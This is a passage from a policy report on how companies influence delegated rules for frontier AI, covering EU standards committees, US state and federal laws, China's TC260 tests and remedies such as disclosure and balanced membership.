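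The main opportunities for influence have therefore moved from drafting to interpretation, but there is not yet good evidence that companies have used them to weaken the rules. Access to the taskforce does not prove influence, and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became more demanding while both companies were signatories. Showing influence would require the taskforce's full minutes, companies' written requests, and drafts of the AI Office's guidance from before and after it heard from the companies. The office could also publish, without revealing trade secrets, how many Model Reports claimed that a model was similarly safe, how many releases went ahead without an outside evaluator, and how often the office objected.

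## Delegated rules for frontier AI in the United States and China

In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most capable AI models that let developers write much of the detail. Federal bodies publish voluntary guidance, and Congress is considering bills that would give the Commerce Department substantial power. In China, a standards committee under state supervision writes numerical tests with companies' help. If company influence depends on who writes the details, it should differ between the two countries.

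### What three state laws leave open

The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for large developers, those earning over $500 million a year. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but is much less specific about what a developer must do to prevent one. A large developer must write, follow and publish its own safety framework, and it decides how much risk is acceptable. It must also describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

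California's law leaves its agencies few rules to write. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, when the Department of Technology must also begin reviewing the law's definitions.

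New York's RAISE Act gives an agency more discretion. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

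Illinois's SB 315 uses the same template and adds an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to requiring independent verification.

| Law | What the company writes | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Safety framework and transparency reports | Agencies: substitutes for incident reports, review of definitions |
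| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Financial regulator: broad rulemaking |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | Auditor: yearly compliance check from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is not fully independent of the developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law has the developer retain the auditor, who checks compliance. If a company's framework promises to test each model every six months for help with biological weapons, an auditor can check the test dates. But if the company changes the interval to twelve months, the audit becomes easier to pass, and the auditor may have no grounds to object.

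None of the three states appeared to have finished a rule on the content of safety frameworks by early December 2026, so there are no drafts or comments to compare. The companies' main chance to influence these laws came earlier, in the legislatures. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047. Fisher Phillips writes that SB 53 replaced "prescriptive engineering mandates" with disclosure and closely matched the blueprint he wanted. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 early, OpenAI and Meta signalled soft support, and industry lobby groups stayed opposed. But the California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. Campaigners may have settled for what they thought Newsom would sign, and how much of his caution came from the companies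 is hard to say.

### California's rules on automated decisions

A finished California rulemaking on a different subject is much better documented. In 2020 the state's voters created a privacy agency and told it to write rules on automated decision-making, including people's right to opt out. The agency published a first discussion draft in November 2023, formally proposed rules a year later and adopted the final version in July 2025. The rules concern ordinary business software, so they provide evidence about how delegation works in California but little about frontier models.

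The most important change was to the definition of the technology. The 2023 draft covered systems that made a decision or helped a human make one. The 2024 proposal covered systems that helped a human only if the help was substantial, meaning that the system's output was a key factor in the decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

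Suppose recruitment software ranks 200 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. The first draft covered this whatever the manager did with the ranking. The second covered it if the ranking was a key factor. The final rules do not cover it if the manager knows how to interpret the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to depart from it. This requires more than a person clicking "approve", but a rejected applicant would find it hard to check whether the manager met these conditions.

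| Subject | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers systems that substantially help a human decide | Covers only systems that replace or substantially replace the human |
| Important decisions | Include insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and health care |
| Profiling for targeted advertising | Opt-out right | Removed from these rules |
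| Training on personal data | Opt-out right for some uses | No opt-out right here; some uses need a risk assessment |

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the proposal exceeded the agency's powers, covered everyday software and would cost too much. Labour and privacy groups asked the agency to keep it. The agency had estimated first-year costs of about $3.5 billion for the full package, which also included rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. After the changes of May 2025, its estimate for the automated decision rules alone fell from $834 million to $143 million, and it expected those rules to no longer apply to about 90% of the businesses originally covered.

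If the number of businesses fell by 90% and the total cost by only 83%, the average cost for each remaining business rose by about 70%. This suggests that the savings came mainly from covering fewer businesses. That may have been sensible if the excluded businesses posed little risk, but the estimates measure only compliance costs, not what consumers lost.

Industry lobbying is one possible explanation for the narrowing, since the final text moved in the direction that business asked for. Pressure from Governor Newsom is another. He wrote to the agency on 23 April 2025 to warn of unintended consequences and substantial costs, and the governor appoints two of its five board members. A group of state legislators had also questioned the agency's authority, as had board member Alastair Mactaggart, who voted in November 2024 against starting the formal rulemaking. Mactaggart had led the campaign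 for the state's privacy law and was not a spokesman for the technology industry.

The dates rule out the simplest account, that Newsom prompted the board to narrow the rules, because the board was already discussing how to do so at its meeting on 4 April. Industry may still have influenced the board. The first narrowing of the definition came before the formal comment period opened, which is consistent with the American studies that found early access more valuable than written comments. The case is good evidence that the rules became more favourable to business, but weaker evidence that business caused the change, because the threat of a legal challenge was real and might have led a careful agency to retreat without any letters from companies.

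### Federal guidance and the companies' own forum

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. In 2024 it set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help develop methods for testing AI.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, the Commerce Department described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid antagonising developers,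 much as the EU's AI Office had a reason to want signatures on the Code.

It is hard to tell whether industry influenced the changes to the institute's draft guidance on preventing misuse. The first version, published in July 2024, drew comments from more than 70 parties. The second, in January 2025, gave more attention to marginal risk, the extra danger that a model adds to what is already available. Developers could use marginal risk to justify releases, as they can with the clauses on it in their own frameworks. But researchers who favour open models had independent reasons to ask for this change, and the second version also added detailed advice on biological and cyber risks.

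Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes papers on how to evaluate models and write safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats. No law gives it power to set rules, but SB 53 requires companies to address "industry-consensus best practices", and a forum of the largest developers is an obvious place for that consensus to form. A developer could help write a practice in the Forum and then cite it in its own safety framework as the industry's view. There is no good evidence yet that members have used the Forum to lower standards, and they may well learn about safety faster by working together.

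### What Congress might delegate

By December 2026, there were three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities |
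| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would delegate the most. It would let CAISI require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing a model, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The size of those bounds would be set in a later decision instead of the statute, and would matter as much to developers as the computing threshold does in Europe. Hashim and colleagues object that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. The delay would also give companies time to meet the people writing the standards.

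Testing by independent organisations requires someone to decide which testers are qualified. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry together develop the supply of evaluators by setting standards for them and securing their funding. Developers know what access evaluators need, but they also have a reason to prefer standards that exclude the evaluators most likely to cause them trouble. Without waiting for a law, a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

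Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals "in bill form" and that it had shared the text with a small number of offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This closely resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

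The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills that followed in December were stronger than any earlier ones, so Anthropic's draft does not seem to have limited how strong later bills could be. This is only partial evidence, because legislators can strengthen a bill's headline powers and still use a company's definitions. Legislators also faced organised pressure from the other side. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards.

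### The dispute over Amodei's plan

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

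Sacks's argument about costs is sound if the rules apply to everyone, but it depends heavily on whether the law sets a revenue threshold and how high. If evaluations and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40% from one with $50 million. With an exemption for companies below $500 million, as in the Illinois audit rule, the smaller company would pay nothing and no covered company would pay more than 4%.

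VandeHei and Allen counter Sacks with safety advocates' view that small models are dangerous too, particularly those that people can download and alter. This is a reason to regulate small developers, but it does not lower their costs and, if anything, strengthens his complaint. Amodei's earlier statements offer a better reply. Lawfare reports that he repeatedly said rules should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A law that followed this advice would avoid most of the harm Sacks describes.

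Amodei's views on liability also count against the simplest version of the charge. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September for product liability instead of an approval regime to discipline AI companies. Amodei wants both liability and an approval regime. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company looking for a low-cost barrier against competitors would more likely ask for legal immunity in return for compliance.

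Anthropic still has a large commercial interest in the result. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition drives companies to take risks, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Under a slowdown, rivals can catch up if only the most advanced model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next, but the leader may keep its lead if every developer's new model has to wait.

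Within about six weeks, critics accused the same company of drafting a law that was too weak and of proposing one that was too strong. Both criticisms could be fair because the texts differ, and either is consistent with the theory that incumbents may want regulation. But nobody has enacted Amodei's plan, so it is at most evidence of what one company wants, which is well short of regulatory capture.

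### Companies on China's TC260

China delegates the technical detail of its AI rules to a cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260. A research institute under the industry ministry runs the committee's secretariat, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides its work. A drafting group prepares a text, the committee publishes it for comment, and experts review it. The national standards authority then issues the most important texts as national standards. The committee can also publish technical documents itself, which is quicker.

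It did so in February 2024 with basic safety requirements for generative AI services. A revised version became a national standard, in force since November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to pass a safety assessment that follows these requirements and register the service with the regulator. This makes compliance close to a condition of entering the market.

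The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds, which the European committee has avoided. A company must test at least 1,000 of its model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. It must also try at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another test limits unnecessary refusals to 5%. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", and most of it concerns censorship, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. Passing gives little information about whether a model could escape human control. TC260's separate AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers, but it is guidance.

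Chinese standards list the organisations that drafted them. For TC260's AI standards, these include state research institutes, universities and companies, often Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The lists do not show who wrote which clause. A company may have asked to take part, or officials may have wanted its engineers. In either case, it can argue that a test is impractical, and it learns early what the regulator will check. It is much less likely to get a political requirement removed if the state considers it essential. Because it needs the regulator's consent to operate, it also has little to gain from refusing to cooperate, as Meta did with the European Code.

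Chinese regulators can still soften rules after proposing them. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data and given them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final rules, issued three months later, required only effective measures to improve data quality, dropped the retraining deadline and exempted systems not offered to the public. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, and the government also wanted a domestic industry that could compete with America's. Lobbying is harder to separate from industrial policy in China than in the United States because the Chinese state owns some of the companies, finances others and publishes few records of its meetings with them.

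### How much the comparison can prove

These cases cannot show how the three systems rank by company influence, because there are too few of them and they differ in subject, politics and legal form all at once. The three state laws share a template, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The privacy rules and most of the Chinese tests deal with other risks, and the federal bills are not law.

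China's case is enough to show that the presence of companies cannot by itself explain why Europe's AI standards have no numerical limits, because China's committee includes companies and produced such limits. Companies can also control the substance of a safety duty without sitting on any committee. Under California's SB 53, developers write the safety framework themselves. Counting committee seats is therefore a poor measure of influence, since it would rank China highest and California lowest.

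## Evidence on safeguards against one-sided influence

Critics of industry influence have proposed many remedies, from publishing committee members' employers to writing safety limits into the law itself. Several have long been used in other fields, but few researchers have measured whether they changed the resulting rules. Each also has a drawback, usually a loss of expertise or a delay.

### Disclosure and the Ombudsman's inquiry

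Disclosure would let outsiders see who writes a standard and what each participant asked for. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in JTC 21 and the influence of large technology companies there. The group wanted the public to see the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

The European Commission answered that it does not receive the minutes directly and holds no list of the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC keep the documents on their own platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Five officials in the AI Office's compliance unit have access to JTC 21's folders there, so they can presumably read minutes that the Commission does not formally hold. In their code of conduct, the standards bodies also tell experts not to identify other participants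 or their employers when using information that is not in the official minutes.

The Commission added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. That is plausible for a late draft, which some customers might use instead of buying the finished standard, but much less so for a list of employers.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on public access to finished standards, not on access to minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness.

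The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

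The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies, so her decision covers the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding, although EU institutions followed 78% of them in the year covered by Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). The suggestion in this case may be harder than average to follow, because the Commission would have to persuade two other organisations. The case took 16 months and ended six weeks after the Commission cited the first AI standard.

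The Commission can use its standards requests to guard against one-sided influence. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A request on the most capable models could also require them to publish how many of the experts work for each company, without naming individuals. The standards bodies could refuse such a request, but Article 41 of the AI Act would then let the Commission write common specifications instead.

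Disclosure makes influence easier to study but doesn't necessarily reduce it. American financial regulators disclosed their meetings on the Volcker rule, which let Krawiec measure how much the financial industry dominated them, but the industry still had those meetings.

Officials may also fail to discount advice properly once they know about a conflict, whereas the regulator in the model of a biased expert discounts it perfectly. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 for those who did not, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference. AI officials may do better than strangers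 in a laboratory because they deal with the same companies repeatedly.

Even a finding of maladministration may achieve little. The Commission began revising its consultation rules after one such finding about how it prepares laws. In *By invitation only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) write that the revision sets no requirements for transparency or balance in targeted consultations and lets a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation. They fear that it could make the practices behind a recent cut in companies' sustainability duties normal procedure. The revision was still under way in October 2026, so the Commission could still add requirements for transparency and balance.

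### Balanced membership

Balance rules limit how many places one kind of interest can hold. The European Parliament twice withheld part of the budget for the Commission's expert groups because it thought companies dominated them, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2014. In 2016 the Commission adopted new rules that generally require public calls for applications and ask officials to seek a balance of interests as far as possible. That wording leaves the Commission considerable discretion. The rules would also do little to balance a group that admits everyone. In the open group on road tests for diesel cars, carmakers made up about half of the attendees because few others could afford to come.

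The EU's financial supervisory authorities, which draft technical standards for the Commission to adopt, have stricter arrangements. Each must consult at least one stakeholder group. The group for banking has 30 members: 13 from financial institutions, 13 who represent employees, consumers, other users and small businesses, and four academics. If the two sets of 13 voted as opposing blocs, the academics would decide the outcome. But bank employees may agree with their employers about a rule that threatens jobs, so the group can be less balanced than it looks.

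Members of these groups who disagree with the majority can, under certain conditions, publish a separate opinion. This may help a consumer group more than an extra seat would, because it leaves a public record of any objection that an official ignores.

Some of the best outcome data come from American committees in which companies, campaigners and officials negotiate a rule before an agency proposes it. Cary Coglianese found in 1997 that the EPA's negotiated rules took about as long as its ordinary ones and were no less likely to be challenged in court. This is evidence against the idea that balanced drafting saves time later. He measured only speed and lawsuits, so his study does not show whether such committees write stricter rules.

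The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial members in the AI Act's advisory forum. Uuk reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected one co-chair from each group. Laura Lázaro Cabrera is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a non-profit, and Catarina Santos Nunes is from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. A company like Starkdata may want quite different things from a developer of frontier models, so dividing members into commercial and non-commercial could hide an important disagreement between companies.

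The forum only gives advice, so it could be criticized as token participation. But the Commission must consult it when preparing a standards request or common specifications, which gives it a formal role in delegated rules. The forum would therefore be consulted on any request about the most capable models. CEN and CENELEC, which would receive the request, would also be consulted because they are permanent members. In November, members were still discussing whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents, so there is no record yet of officials acting on the forum's advice.

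### Paying weaker participants

Being allowed to attend meetings is of little use to a group that cannot afford to prepare for them. The EU gives grants to consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations to help with this, and the European Commission reports that these organisations have taken part in more technical work as funding has grown. It also acknowledges that long projects, the governance of standards bodies and a lack of skills still limit their participation.

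ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS make a similar point in their *Proposal of the Annex III*, which distinguishes "access" from "effective participation" and asks CEN and CENELEC to change their governance. The four organisations have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with what the Commission found. Both accounts concern participation, not whether any standard improved.

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume on regulatory capture, Daniel Schwarcz studied three US programmes that strengthen consumers' voice in insurance regulation. He tentatively concluded that such programmes can improve rules and reduce the risk of capture, depending on how legislators design them.

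The EU mostly pays organisations to take part, while California's insurance law also makes payment depend on results. An advocate who represents consumers there can recover reasonable costs after making a "substantial contribution" to a decision. This discourages groups from attending meetings just to justify a grant. But a group has to cover its costs first, and it could be reluctant to annoy the official who judges its contribution.

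For frontier AI, funding would solve only part of the problem. A consumer group with a larger grant could hire a good engineer, but the engineer would still know less about an unreleased model than the company that built it. Funding would be more useful if it came with access to the model or the company's test results.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

The Commission rejected expert-group rules for the standards committees, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But the 2016 rules apply that ban only to people who serve in a personal capacity, and companies can join as organisations that openly represent an interest. A standards committee could make the same distinction, so that a Microsoft engineer would represent Microsoft, and a consultant who claimed to be independent would have to show it.

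Researchers have rarely measured how conflicts of interest affect decisions, but Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) did so for American drug regulation. They studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Excluding these people would not have changed the overall result of any vote in the study.

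In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members of these committees with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote for it, but members with ties to several competing companies did not. A rule against all industry ties might therefore exclude useful experts for little benefit. A rule against depending on one company would exclude fewer of them, and would suit the appointment of outside evaluators for AI models. It would help less when an evaluator writes a general test, since all the evaluator's clients might prefer a lenient one.

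The Ombudsman is also examining a possible conflict of interest within the Commission. In June 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the engineering company Siemens, became the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. Campaign groups wrote to the Commission that month, arguing that his business activities could compromise his independence. The Commission did not reply, and in September the Ombudsman asked it to respond, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026).

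By 12 November the inquiry covered the alleged conflict itself, after four civil society organisations complained. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) identifies the rules at issue as those on EU staff and special advisers. EU staff law allows a special adviser to have another job, so Snabe's position at Siemens does not by itself break the rules. The case is more likely to depend on what checks the Commission made. The Ombudsman had not announced a finding by early December.

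The envoy's task is to promote the use of AI in industry, not to write safety rules. On 18 November, however, he presented his plans to the AI Board, which gives an opinion on codes of practice for the most capable models. The presentation gave him access to people who will be consulted on the next version of the Code, but it does not show that he has influence over it.

### Technical staff and independent tests

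A regulator with its own experts needs less help from companies. In another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Nolan McCarty argues that in complex fields, agencies struggle to find expertise outside the industry they regulate, which biases policy towards that industry. If so, hiring engineers should reduce the bias, though AI companies can usually pay them much more than regulators can.

The Commission has often relied on outside consultants to check standards, and they frequently found problems only after the drafts were finished. For AI it uses its own staff, who follow the work from the start. However, of the seven Commission officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five belong to a unit that will also help judge the finished standards. They will know the texts well, but they may find it awkward to reject work they have discussed with the drafters for years.

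Independent testing found excess emissions from Volkswagen diesel cars that official tests had missed for years. In 2013 a few researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on American roads. They reported the next year that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Californian officials followed up with tests in their own laboratory, and Volkswagen admitted cheating in 2015.

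Good measurements do not help much, though, if decision-makers are unwilling to use them. The European Commission had similar evidence from 2010, but governments still voted in 2015 to let new cars exceed the limit.

### Rules that the Commission writes itself

Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Patricia Shaw of Beyond Reach Consulting propose dividing standard-setting between standards bodies and the Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would continue to write rules that mainly make products work together or ensure minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would lead an open process to write common specifications where people's interests conflict directly with a provider's, or where the need to protect them is politically disputed.

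The case for a separate track is stronger for AI. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, legislators had never used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights before the AI Act. A committee with expertise in product specifications may have no particular authority on discrimination.

Yeung and Shaw leave the exact criteria and procedures to further work, and some rules for frontier models would be hard to classify. A limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon protects health and safety, which suggests the first track. But the developer's interests may conflict with everyone else's, and people would certainly dispute the limit, which suggests the second. Unless the criteria settled such cases, companies and campaigners would probably argue first about which track to use and then about the rule itself.

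The Commission has already written common specifications for some medical products. For certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV, the specifications prescribe how many samples a manufacturer must test and how accurate the results must be. This shows that a public body can set numerical limits for a technical product. But public drafting can be slow. The Commission adopted these specifications in July 2022, several weeks after the law they support began to apply. Scientists also understand how to measure the accuracy of a blood test far better than how to measure the dangers of an AI model.

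The risk of politicised drafting is probably a more serious objection. Member states vote on common specifications, as they did on the diesel conformity factor, which they weakened. Moving a standard from a private committee to a public one could therefore replace companies' engineers with ministries that want to protect the same companies. The diesel procedure at least left minutes showing which governments had asked for what, whereas JTC 21's minutes are not public.

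### Limits in the law itself

Legislators could also set the most important limits themselves, so that companies have less to gain from lobbying over the details. The US Congress did this in 1970, when it ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% within five years. The companies lobbied for delays and won several, and Congress weakened a similar limit on nitrogen oxides. But carmakers began fitting catalytic converters with the 1975 models, and the full hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980. Much of the lobbying took place in Congress, where voters could see who supported a delay.

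A fixed limit can also become unreasonable. From 1958, American law banned any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in animals. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover residues that posed very little risk, but Congress did not stop applying it to pesticides until 1996.

Limits on AI models would become outdated much faster. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model as capable as one that once needed 10^25 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^24, and would fall below the AI Act's threshold. Cheaper chips would meanwhile push more ordinary models above the threshold, so it would be too lax for some models and too strict for others.

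A legislature could guard against one-sided influence by letting the regulator tighten a limit on its own but requiring a new vote to loosen it. Companies would then have to lobby for weaker limits in public. However, a limit that was set too strictly at first would be slow to correct, and nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to rule out such mistakes. The legislature would also have to protect the test method. Otherwise, a committee could loosen the limit by changing the test instead of the law, as happened with diesel cars.

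### Three cases compared

Three earlier cases suggest roughly what each safeguard might have achieved. In JTC 21, employees of one company reportedly spoke for several countries. In the diesel case, governments raised the temporary factor to 2.1. In the Code, large-scale discrimination became an optional risk after Google and Microsoft asked for this.

| Safeguard | One company in several delegations | Diesel factor of 2.1 | Discrimination in the Code |
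|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Would reveal it | Might have embarrassed some governments | Would show who asked, and when |
| Balanced membership | Would help if it limited places per company | Little effect on a vote by governments | Little effect; companies were already a minority |
| Public funding | More people to object | More critics in the working group | Better-prepared objections |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Would expose consultants' clients | No clear effect | Would cover the contractors, not the companies |
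| In-house staff and testing | Little effect | Supplied evidence that governments discounted | Little effect on a choice of values |
| Public drafting | Would remove the delegations | Already in place | Largely in place already |
| Limit in the law | Less for the committee to decide | Already in place, but not for the test | Would work if the law listed the risks |

Disclosure is the only safeguard that would probably have helped in all three cases, and it is among the cheapest. Its effect would have depended on someone using the information. In the JTC 21 case, a chair who knew that seven speakers had the same employer could have counted them as one voice without any new law. The diesel vote would have been harder to change, because several governments might have defended their car industries just as firmly in public.

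Writing limits into the law would have settled the dispute over discrimination most directly, but it would also have fixed the list of risks in 2024. If legislators had left out a danger that became clear only later, such as models that escape from a test environment, they would have had to amend the Act to add it.
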